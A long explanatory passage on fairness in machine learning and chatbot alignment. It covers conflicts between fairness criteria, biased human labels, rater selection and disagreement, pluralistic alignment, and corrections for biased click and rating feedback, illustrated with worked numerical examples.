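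Exact equality is a strict standard, so developers often accept approximate equality. One version of demographic parity requires the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions to be at least 80 per cent, following a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. On the website, half of group A's comments and 80 per cent of group B's stay up, a ratio of 62.5 per cent, so the classifier fails even this looser test. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the closer a score comes to meeting all three of their conditions, the closer the data must be to allowing perfect prediction or having equal base rates. Even so, a moderate tolerance helps. Chouldechova found that letting the PPV differ slightly between groups in the COMPAS data allowed a wide range of error rates. If the website accepts a PPV of 0.85 for group A and 0.75 for group B, with the same FNR, the false positive rates become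 about 14 per cent for group A and 7 per cent for group B, so group A's rate is twice group B's instead of four times. This still requires a more accurate classifier for group A, which may require better data.

The conflict disappears when base rates are equal, and Kusner and colleagues argue that unequal base rates are a reason to change what the model predicts. Loan defaults, for example, may depend on the protected attribute because prejudiced employers reject one group and unemployed people can't repay their loans. The record of defaults then already reflects the injustice. Kusner and colleagues propose predicting only the part of the outcome that group membership doesn't cause. If the causal model is right, this part is independent of the group, and the conflict no longer matters. However, a lender who used these predictions would still lose money on unpaid loans. Whether lenders or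 taxpayers should pay for the effects of other people's prejudice is a political question.

The more practical reply is to accept the theorems and choose a criterion for each decision. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for hiring or university admissions, where a law or policy may require proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The same score can also call for different treatment depending on its use. Some American agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, so a high score is a benefit. If the website deletes comments at once and allows no appeal, the false positive rate should matter most, because each false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong. If the classifier only moves comments to the front of a moderator's queue, a false positive does little harm, and the false negative rate matters more to the people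 the abuse targets.

When base rates differ, the most accurate predictor generally violates equalized odds, so enforcing it makes predictions worse for somebody. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, call equalized odds and related criteria "ultimately misleading". *Classification* still defends measuring error rates, because they show who is harmed by the mistakes and give developers a reason to collect better data. Better data cannot always close the gap in error rates. For example, the gap will remain if people in one group default on loans more often because they hold insecure jobs and nobody can foresee the layoffs. A large gap like this may be a reason not to use prediction at all. *Relative notions of fairness* concludes that the theorems reveal moral dilemmas that would exist without the statistics. This seems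 right, since a human moderator with the same error rates would face the same choice.

### When the label is itself a judgment

Equalized odds, equal opportunity, calibration and predictive parity are all defined using the outcome $Y$, so their reliability depends on the accuracy of the labels. *FairBalance* (2021), which proposes a way to achieve equalized odds, lists this as one of the criterion's major limitations. The COMPAS data have the same problem. Chouldechova notes that, according to FBI statistics, the police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending had in fact done so. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calculates how far unrecorded offences could distort comparisons between Black and white defendants in the same data. Under some assumptions about these offences,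 the true disparity could run in the opposite direction to the measured one.

At least there is a fact about whether a defendant committed another crime. A label from human feedback records only what somebody thought.

Suppose the website's moderators misread group A's dialect. In each group, 200 of the 1,000 comments are actually abusive. The moderators recognise all the abusive comments but also label 300 of group A's 800 harmless comments abusive. The labels therefore show base rates of 50 per cent for group A and 20 per cent for group B, as before. The table compares three classifiers. The middle one has equal error rates measured against the labels, and the calculation assumes that it removes wrongly labelled comments as often as truly abusive ones.

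| Classifier | FPR against labels (A / B) | FNR against labels (A / B) | Equalized odds against labels | Truly harmless comments removed (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the moderators exactly | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | Passes | 37.5% / 0% |
| Adjusted to have equal error rates | 5% / 5% | 20% / 20% | Passes | 33% / 5% |
| Removes only truly abusive comments | 0% / 0% | 60% / 0% | Fails | 0% / 0% |

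The classifier that copies the moderators also satisfies predictive parity and calibration, because it predicts every label correctly. Perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, but here it means reproducing the moderators' prejudice exactly. The classifier that makes no mistakes about abuse fails, because the 300 harmless comments it does not flag are labeled abusive and therefore count as misses.

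*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns that training a fair classifier on faulty labels can create a false impression of fairness. It also shows that if moderators make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds against their labels also has equal true positive rates against the truth, provided that it learns about the truth only through the labels. Careless moderators therefore distort the test less than prejudiced ones. In a simulation for *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022), the researchers wrongly flipped 40 per cent of the majority's labels and between 0 and 45 per cent of the minority's. Unless the two rates matched, the best possible classifier did not satisfy equalized odds, so enforcing it could not recover that classifier.

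Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, and in this example it correctly rejects the copying classifier, which removes 50 per cent of group A's comments and 20 per cent of group B's, and accepts the accurate one, which removes 20 per cent from each. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) proves a related result for a model in which one group's labels are biased: thresholds that achieve demographic parity on the biased data also achieve it on correct data, but thresholds that equalise true positive rates on the biased data do not equalise them on correct data.

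But demographic parity doesn't reliably detect biased labels. If half of group A's reported comments really were abusive, an accurate classifier would also fail demographic parity. Its labels and removals would match those of the copying classifier in the biased case, so no test that uses only groups, labels and outputs could distinguish the two cases. Hardt and colleagues prove a similar limit for all such tests, including their own.

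Human judgment can still affect individual and counterfactual fairness, although neither compares outputs with labels. If the developer sets the distance metric $d$ by asking the same moderators which comments are alike, the moderators may well rate harmless comments in group A's dialect as similar to abusive ones. Counterfactual fairness could expose the classifier that copies the moderators' labels, but only if the analyst already suspects that dialect affects the labels and includes that effect in the causal model. Measuring equal opportunity against arrest records cannot correct for uneven policing, so Kusner and colleagues recommend modelling the differences in policing explicitly.

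The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the data. As with the northern prompts, speakers of the dialect could rejudge a sample, and on these figures they would find 60 per cent of group A's comments labelled abusive to be harmless. A written rule about abuse would help settle disagreements between the speakers and the moderators. *Classification* suggests that where people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to stop training on labels altogether.

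Comparisons of chatbot answers are harder to check in this way. A reward model could agree with raters equally often on every group's prompts and still reproduce their prejudice, and there is rarely a rule that makes one answer correct. A second panel comparing the two museum answers could only add another preference, and the developer would still have to decide whose preference should count.

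## Fairness to raters, to users and to the people described

Researchers designed demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration for systems that make one decision about one person, such as whether to grant a loan. A chatbot writes open-ended text that can affect both the user who asked for it and the people it describes. That text also depends on raters, who may never meet the user or the people described.

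Suppose a restaurant manager asks a chatbot to write a reference for a deaf waiter who has applied for a job at a hotel. The waiter is punctual and good with customers, but the manager says deaf staff are hard work and wants the letter to warn the hotel. The chatbot can write the letter as requested, or describe the waiter's work and leave out the warning. Suppose also that ten raters compared two letters of this kind during training. Seven preferred the letter with the warning because it followed the instructions, and the other three, including the only deaf rater, objected to it.

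### What fairness requires in each role

Raters can claim an equal voice, with no rater's judgment counting for more than another's. If the developer counts votes, the obedient letter wins seven to three. The developer could instead call the majority's preference a bias and correct for it, but the comparisons cannot show whether it is one. *BA-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for reducing systematic rater bias, notes that preference data determine such biases only up to a common offset. The data show how raters differ, but if all of them lean toward obedient letters by the same amount, the data look the same as if obedient letters were better. Someone therefore has to decide which tendencies count as bias, and *BA-DPO* recommends involving the people affected. The method also estimates each rater's bias, and developers should treat those estimates as personal data.

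Users can claim equal service. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, calls this *first-person fairness*, or fairness toward the person taking part in the chat. Much of the earlier research examined *third-person fairness*, which is fairness toward people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants. The OpenAI team wanted a first-person standard because people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

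First-person fairness compares users with one another, so a chatbot violates it by writing the warning for a white manager and omitting it for a Black one, or the reverse. It doesn't entitle a manager to the letter as requested. A chatbot that omits the warning for everybody treats its users equally, though it frustrates some of them.

The waiter described in the letter has a claim to be portrayed fairly, and to be judged fairly if the hotel relies on it. His position is the weakest of all because he neither rates letters nor uses the chatbot. He may never see what it wrote about him, so his objection will not reach the training data.

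*Machine Learning from Human Preferences* suggests a way to weigh these claims, using an idea from the economist Amartya Sen. It separates preferences about a person's own life from "nosy" preferences about other people's lives. The manager's taste for short, formal letters is his own business, but his wish to warn the hotel about deaf people is nosy, and so are the seven raters' votes. The course text would let a system override a preference that severely harms a third party, or one that a person formed while tired or manipulated, as long as the system explains the override and allows an appeal. On that view, the chatbot should leave out the warning and tell the manager that it has done so.

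Overriding users is risky too, because the developer may enforce the standards of a dominant group. If the chatbot also softened every blunt sentence, it would interfere most with managers from places where references are normally blunt, giving them worse service. A narrow rule against demeaning remarks avoids most of this problem.

Similar conflicts arise in recommender systems. Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, considers a site that recommends jobs. Fairness to job seekers might require that men and women with similar qualifications see jobs with similar salaries. Fairness to employers might require that jobs at minority-owned businesses reach the best candidates as often as jobs at white-owned ones. If men are more optimistic about getting highly paid jobs and so click on them more often, a system that learns from clicks may show women lower-paid jobs even though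 it follows everyone's feedback accurately.

### Why demographic parity does not fit free text

A letter is not a decision, so demographic parity has no rate to compare. A developer can create one by having a person or a program grade each text. Let $L(y)=1$ if the grader calls text $y$ positive. Parity then means

$$P(L(Y)=1 \mid G=a) = P(L(Y)=1 \mid G=b).$$

This equation describes the grader's label, and a different label may give a different result. If the chatbot writes 100 references for deaf waiters and 100 for hearing waiters with similar records, and the grader labels 90 in each group positive, the references pass. But the hotel will probably hire the hearing waiters if most of their references praise their skill while most of those for deaf waiters praise their courage.

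Comparing how a system treats different groups of users is harder still, because the groups ask for different things. If one group mostly wants help with code and another with cover letters, the average difference in the answers they receive may come entirely from their requests. Researchers therefore often keep the request the same, change only the user's name or stated group, and compare the answers. They must still decide whether the answers should match.

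### When answers should differ between groups

In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew controversy for producing pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, trace such failures to the assumption that any distinction between groups is unfair. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rested on this assumption.

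*Difference awareness* is their term for a model's ability to treat groups differently where it should. In one of their questions, a clothing store forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, and the model must choose which item the store might refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. This is a *descriptive* question, which has a factual answer. The answer to a *normative* question, such as whether a white American should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party, depends on a value. The designers of a normative test have to state that value so that people who disagree with it can reject the test.

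Each of their eight benchmarks has 1,000 questions on which the groups differ and 1,000 on which they do not. Let $A$ be the number of questions in the first set on which the model picks the right group, and $F$ the number in the second set on which it wrongly picks one. The two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+F}.$$

A model with $A=600$ and $F=200$ scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 0.75 on the second measure. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness. The second measure penalises a model that treats groups differently in every case.

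Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which looked fairest on popular older benchmarks, scored nearly perfectly on those but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Prompting a model to be unbiased usually reduced its difference awareness. With such a prompt, a model whose output had correctly stated that women were overrepresented in an occupation would state the opposite. Prompts to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so general progress alone may not solve the problem.

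A developer training a model therefore has to sort requests first. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, uses three labels. A request is *invariant* if the attribute is irrelevant, so a Black user and a white user should get the same cooking instructions. It is *dependent* if a good answer needs the attribute, since a list of notable female filmmakers must contain different names from a list of male ones. It is *agnostic* if either approach is acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

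Whether a personal attribute should be labelled relevant depends on the request. For example, a waiter's deafness is irrelevant to a reference about his punctuality and service, but essential if a hotel asks how to make his interview accessible. If he asks how to calm his nerves before the interview, general advice and advice that mentions deafness could both be good answers.

Researchers at Meta wrote a labelling policy with domain experts, and an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used it to label 2,582 pairs of prompts. It labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, 379 dependent and 466 agnostic. These proportions partly reflect the policy, which made "invariant" the default for positively framed requests and required the model to cite the specific content that should differ before labelling a pair dependent. Demir and colleagues call the underlying judgments contestable and withhold their scoring rubrics to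 avoid presenting the labels as ground truth. Experts are well placed to judge whether a medical risk depends on sex, but they have less authority over whether a Black entrepreneur who asks about loans would want to hear about discrimination by lenders. Black entrepreneurs, who may disagree among themselves, should have a say in that.

### Three forms of pluralism

People also disagree about values, and averaging their preferences hides the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect that disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

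*Overton pluralism* means that a response should cover all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. A response about car-free streets might present the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping the present access.

*Steerable pluralism* means that the model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. For example, if a user asks it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, the whole answer should follow from that priority.

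*Distributional pluralism* means the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50 per cent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions when asked repeatedly.

A model can match a population's overall answers perfectly and still be wrong about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still matches the overall figure of 50 per cent.

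In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. They counted a view as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models covered about 39 per cent of views on average, and even the best answers from all eight together covered only 69 per cent.

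An answer's score depends on whether views or people count equally. Participants held six distinct views on gun control. An answer that covered two of these views, one held by about 61 per cent of participants and the other by 5 per cent, would score 0.33 if every view had equal weight and 0.66 if every person did.

The three forms can also conflict. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models showed a narrower range of views once a user's own belief was known. Sorensen and colleagues reported that standard alignment training may reduce distributional pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of diversity to training that removes poor answers and merges several views into one longer answer. The same training can therefore appear to reduce pluralism on one measure and increase it on another.

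None of this protects the waiter by itself. Under the same conditions as for the museum answers with $\beta=1$, the chatbot writes the demeaning letter seven times in ten, which is distributional pluralism with respect to the raters. A steerable model is no safer, because the manager steers it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may need to rule out some perspectives, such as hate speech, and that this choice may be subjective. Overton pluralism has the same difficulty, since someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a badly chosen range gives false balance to weak views.

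### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that the technical definitions of fairness do not carry over to general-purpose language models. They go further than Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that some definitions conflict with one another, by claiming that such a model cannot in practice meet even one demanding definition across all its uses. They acknowledge that their argument is informal and that they have not proved a theorem.

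One argument against *fairness through unawareness*, the practice of hiding protected attributes from a model, is that it suits language models poorly. They learn from text full of such attributes and can often guess a writer's age, location or gender. Deleting the attributes also damages the text. If a story explains that a woman found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, removing her origin removes the explanation. The argument is sound, but losing this approach matters little, because hiding an attribute can make a system less fair anyway, as the car insurance example of Kusner and colleagues shows.

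Chatbots also change what it means to be fair to those who produce information. A search engine can try to divide visits fairly among websites, but a chatbot that explains how to roast coffee beans may send no visitors to any of the sites it learned from. Those sites may still have a claim to payment or credit, which equal exposure doesn't address.

The central argument is that a general-purpose chatbot has no single population on which to test it, whereas a court can test a risk score on the defendants in its own district. How a chatbot should use personal information also depends on the task. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Anthis and colleagues thought that the methods of 2024 could not feasibly change how a model uses such information in one task without affecting the others.

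The Meta study weakens that last point. Demir and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of requests and enforced consistency only where race or gender was irrelevant. The model's answers stayed good where race or gender mattered. This is evidence that developers can make a model's use of an attribute depend on the request, though the study covered only one racial and one gender comparison.

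A more general reply, which Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend, is to assess one use at a time. If the hotel uses a chatbot to sort applicants into "interview" and "reject", there is again a decision and a population, so demographic parity has the same meaning as it does for loans. Equalized odds also requires a trustworthy record of who was suitable. *LangFair* (2025), a free software package, computes fairness measures from a model's answers to prompts that the user supplies for a particular use. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) examines language models that grade call-centre staff. Because the output is a grade, the researchers could measure how often controlled changes to the prompt flipped a judgment and how far they moved the score.

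Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *Bias in Language Models* that bias tests need to be specific to the task. They gave seven models three artificial tests of gender bias about occupations, such as working out whether "she" refers to a physician or a secretary. They also had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for learners of English. The least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. Bias in one realistic task was also a poor predictor of bias in another.

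That finding supports testing each use, but it also supports part of the impossibility argument, because a good result for reference letters is little evidence of fairness in the many uses that nobody has tested. When Eloundou and colleagues sorted ChatGPT prompts into 66 common tasks, the tasks covered only about a third of the prompts. A developer can therefore present evidence that a chatbot is fair in a particular use, on a stated measure, but has no good basis for calling it fair in general. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which offers a more efficient way to estimate gaps between groups from a model's outputs, warns that even a system that satisfies the chosen measure can do substantial harm, and recommends combining such audits with evidence from affected users.

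Testing systems separately can also miss unfairness that arises when they are used together. Suppose the hotel uses one program to assess references and another to assess application forms, and interviews only applicants who pass both. Each program passes half of the deaf applicants and half of the hearing ones, so each satisfies demographic parity. But if both programs pass the same hearing applicants, while their results for deaf applicants are unrelated, half of the hearing applicants get an interview and only a quarter of the deaf applicants do. The hotel would find this disparity only by testing the whole selection process.

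## What feedback records and whom it leaves out

A reward model can learn a preference only if someone who holds it takes part, sees an answer that satisfies it, and has a way to say so. Paid comparisons and logged behaviour each miss some people's preferences, for different reasons.

### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI to judge answers for InstructGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It tested whether candidates agreed with its researchers, including on which text to flag as sensitive. At least 96 per cent of the data was in English. For an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI surveyed its labellers and found that they came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be white and American. *WebGPT* (2021),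 which describes a system that answers questions by searching the web, reports that 56 contractors supplied the data but five of them supplied about half.

Developers have since become less open. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents on six families of language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found little about how companies choose and train raters, or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) reports that outsiders can rarely tell who labelled the datasets used to train reward models.

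The best evidence comes from datasets that researchers built to study raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains people's conversations with chatbots about subjects they chose, including controversial ones, and their scores for the answers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety judgments on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, in which raters chose the best of four answers.

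| Dataset | Raters | Countries | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | 68,371 scored answers |
| DICES-990 | 173 | US and India | 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters each |
| DICES-350 | 123 | US | 350 conversations, with every rater judging all of them |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons, 66 per cent of them not in English |

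Even these pools leave people out. PRISM's raters all speak English, and most are white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset from several countries, criticises PRISM as heavily skewed towards the West. Community Alignment covers more languages but no country in Africa or East Asia.

Broad recruitment does not have to cost much. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for all 1,500 people. Finding the people was harder, because the recruitment site could match samples to the census only in Britain and the US, and its workers elsewhere were mostly in Europe and North America. The team had to run 33 separate country studies with quotas to keep those regions from dominating.

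### What a wider pool changes

The choice of raters affects how chatbots rank. In PRISM, Google's palm-2 fell four places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in the US. Llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced noisy rankings, so some of the movement between regions may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues simulated a developer who asks a small group to choose one chatbot for everybody. In the US data, a chatbot chosen by 100 men generally served the population worse than one chosen by a representative sample of 100 people. A chatbot chosen by 100 white people appeared to serve the population slightly better on average, but left people who were not white worse off.

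A varied pool of raters is of little use if the answers they choose from are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If all four answers offered are secular, a religious rater still has to pick one, and the dataset records a preference for a secular answer.

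Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in total, about answers that expressed different values. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular reasoning and personal autonomy. The English answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15 per cent of these sets of four contained an answer that expressed traditional values.

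Their remedy is to have one model write all four answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. This raised the figure to 60 per cent. The researchers then trained models on each kind of data to favour a particular value. Models trained on the independent answers expressed that value better than the originals only about half the time, which is no better than chance, while those trained on the varied answers did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that models can learn such preferences from the varied data, but not how well they would learn those of real raters, because an AI judge made the choices. Another drawback is that when answers are written to differ in values, the developer may learn less about smaller differences between the answers a model normally gives.

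### Dialect, identity and belief

Raters can also misjudge people whose way of speaking they don't share. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on each of two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive language. The first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in English typical of white Americans. The second wrongly flagged 26.0 and 4.5 per cent, respectively, as abusive. The crowdworkers' labels determined which tweets counted as inoffensive, so these figures leave out any harmless tweets that the crowdworkers had marked as offensive.

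The researchers then asked new raters about 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, raters said that 42.5 per cent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. When the researchers pointed out the dialect in the instructions, the figure fell to 33.1 per cent, and when they asked raters to consider the writer's likely race, it fell to 30.1 per cent. This remedy requires only a few extra sentences in the instructions. However, three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The method also relies on software that guesses the dialect from the words, and telling raters about dialect or race could lead them to excuse real abuse.

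Hiring more Black raters might not be enough, according to *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). In its first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Black and white raters did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts that were hostile to Black people as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). For posts in the dialect, the corresponding correlation was only 0.09. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters judged posts in the dialect to be somewhat more offensive and more racist, though some of those posts also contained swear words.

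Balancing a pool by race may therefore leave it unbalanced in the beliefs that affect the labels. A developer could ask raters about those beliefs, but the questions are intrusive and the answers are sensitive personal data. Both studies concern social media posts, and the effects may differ in size for chatbot answers.

### How disagreement disappears

Suppose 100 raters judge whether a joke about an ethnic group is offensive. Twenty of them belong to the group, and 14 of those 20 (70 per cent) object to the joke, compared with 16 of the other 80 (20 per cent). In total, 30 of the 100 raters object.

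Rating guidelines can remove disagreement among raters before anyone records it. If 30 of 100 raters find a joke offensive, but the guidelines count a joke as offensive only when it contains a slur and this one doesn't, all 100 should mark it inoffensive, and nobody can recover the 30 objections later.

A quality filter can remove the people who disagree. Suppose a group makes up 20 of 100 raters, and 14 of its members are among the 30 raters who object to most jokes of a certain kind. A developer who drops anyone who often disagrees with the majority will lose all 30, and the group's share will fall from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent (6 of 70). The remaining raters agree perfectly, which looks like an improvement in quality.

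A majority vote keeps the raters but discards the objections. Aroyo and colleagues note that most labelling tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If the developer draws five at random from a large pool in which 30 per cent object, the chance that at least three of them do is

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.16.$$

About 84 per cent of such jokes would therefore receive the label "inoffensive", which would not show how many people objected or who they were.

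Developers need some way to remove careless work. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350, for reasons such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Testing for effort is safer than testing for agreement, but the published counts show that this filter removed 14 of the 61 men and only 5 of the 62 women. The numbers are small and the men may have rushed more, but developers would miss such a shift if they didn't compare the pool before and after filtering.

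Relying on experts instead of a crowd also changes the ratings. In DICES-350, the crowd's majority disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34 per cent of conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may be better at applying Google's policy without being better judges of what users would find harmful.

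The most direct remedy is to have several people judge each item and to keep every label, linked to a code for the rater. In PRISM and an early Anthropic dataset, only one person judged each prompt, so there is no record of where raters would have disagreed. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, returned to PRISM because few datasets link people's choices to detailed profiles. But such profiles put raters' privacy at risk, and repeated judgments are expensive. The 104 remaining raters in DICES-350 produced 36,400 ratings of 350 conversations. With five raters per conversation, the same number of ratings would have covered 7,280 conversations.

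### Why a click is not a preference

Logged behaviour avoids guidelines and panels, but its meaning is less clear. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* expresses the difficulty as

$$P(B \mid M, C) \neq P(B \mid M),$$

where $B$ is what a person does, $M$ is what the person thinks or wants, and $C$ is the person's circumstances. A reader may click on a headline because it is misleading. A long session with a chatbot may mean that the user enjoys it, or that the user has asked the same question five times without getting a useful answer. People who use screen readers may spend longer on a page because it is badly designed, and a system that treats time as enjoyment would then recommend more such pages to them.

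The course text suggests adding people's circumstances to the model of their preferences. For example, if a reviewer already has $n$ papers to read, the model could subtract $\lambda n$ from the reviewer's predicted willingness to take another paper. The developer needs more data to estimate $\lambda$ and can correct only for circumstances that the system records.

*Position bias* arises because people tend to look at the top of a list first and often stop there. In a simple model, the chance of a click is $\theta_k\,\mu$, where $\theta_k$ is the chance that a user looks at position $k$ and $\mu$ is the chance that a user who sees the item clicks on it. Suppose two articles, one in the first position and one in the fifth, both have $\mu = 0.5$. If 90 per cent of users look at the first position and 30 per cent at the fifth, the first article receives clicks from 45 per cent of users and the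 second from 15 per cent, although people like them equally.

### Correcting for what people saw

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for unequal exposure by giving more weight to clicks on items that users were less likely to see. Suppose a video site has 1,000 users. A gardening video reaches 100 of them and gets 20 clicks, while a football video reaches 900 and gets 90. Football gets more clicks, but gardening has the higher rate per view, at 20 per cent against 10 per cent.

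Let $c_i = 1$ if user $i$ clicks and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the chance that the user sees the video. The estimated share of users who would click if everyone saw it is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{p_i}.$$

Each gardening click counts as $1/0.1 = 10$ clicks, which gives 200 out of 1,000, or 20 per cent. Each football click counts as $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, which gives 100 out of 1,000, or 10 per cent. The method works because a user clicks with probability $p_i\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the chance of a click once the user has seen the video, so dividing by $p_i$ leaves $\mu_i$.

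This correction works only if the developer knows each $p_i$ or estimates it well, and every user has some chance of seeing the video. Among users with the same $p_i$, those who see the video must be no keener on it than those who don't. If the site shows the gardening video only to keen gardeners, the estimate of 20 per cent applies only to them, and weighting can't supply other people's missing clicks. A video's position must also affect only whether people see it. If users also click the first video because they trust the ranking, the correction is incomplete.

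Showing videos in random order to a small share of users makes the probabilities known, but those users get worse recommendations.

The other difficulty is variance. If users act independently and $p$ and $\mu$ are the same for everyone, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\mu}{p} - \mu^2\right).$$

With 1,000 users, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for football and 4.4 points for gardening. If only 1 per cent of users saw the gardening video, the standard error would be 14 points, too large for the 20 per cent estimate to be of much use. The correction is therefore least reliable for items the system rarely shows, which may include those a minority of users would value most.

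Developers often cap the weights to limit this noise, but this leaves some of the original bias in place. With a cap of 5, the gardening video's 20 clicks count as only 100, so it appears no more popular than football.

It is often unknown whether such corrections make recommendations fairer. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) reviews 24 studies that tested remedies for bias, including reweighting, while a system kept learning from its users. Just over half of the studies measured only performance. Initial gaps in exposure can grow over repeated rounds of training.

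### Who bothers to answer

When OpenAI let all ChatGPT users rate answers, people in 193 countries could take part. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) calls this a significant improvement in the diversity of the people who give feedback. But, as with Meta's hearts, users who rate answers may differ from those who don't.

Suppose younger users press thumbs up on 2 per cent of the answers they find good, and older users on 0.5 per cent. Each group receives 10,000 answers and finds half of them good, so the developer records 100 thumbs up from younger users and 25 from older users. A new version raises the share of good answers to 60 per cent for younger users and lowers it to 30 per cent for older users. The total rises from 125 thumbs up to 135, although the number of good answers falls from 10,000 to 9,000.

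Dividing the number of thumbs ratings from each group by the rate at which that group gives them would reveal the decline. But the developer can't learn that rate from the ratings alone, because a user who gives no rating may be dissatisfied or merely busy. The developer could ask a random sample of users directly whether an answer was good, but this interrupts them and still misses those who ignore the question.

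Paid feedback can also leave people out when developers send the most work to the most productive people. In its conference-reviewing example, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* says this is likely to exclude junior reviewers, people who write in a second language and people who care for relatives. It raises the same concern about *active learning*, in which the system selects the questions whose answers should improve it most.

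The complaint about active learning holds under some conditions. Suppose a rater prefers one answer with probability $\sigma(a\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward and $a$ measures how consistently the rater chooses. The statistical information about $\Delta$ in one comparison is

$$a^2\,\sigma(a\Delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(a\Delta)\big).$$

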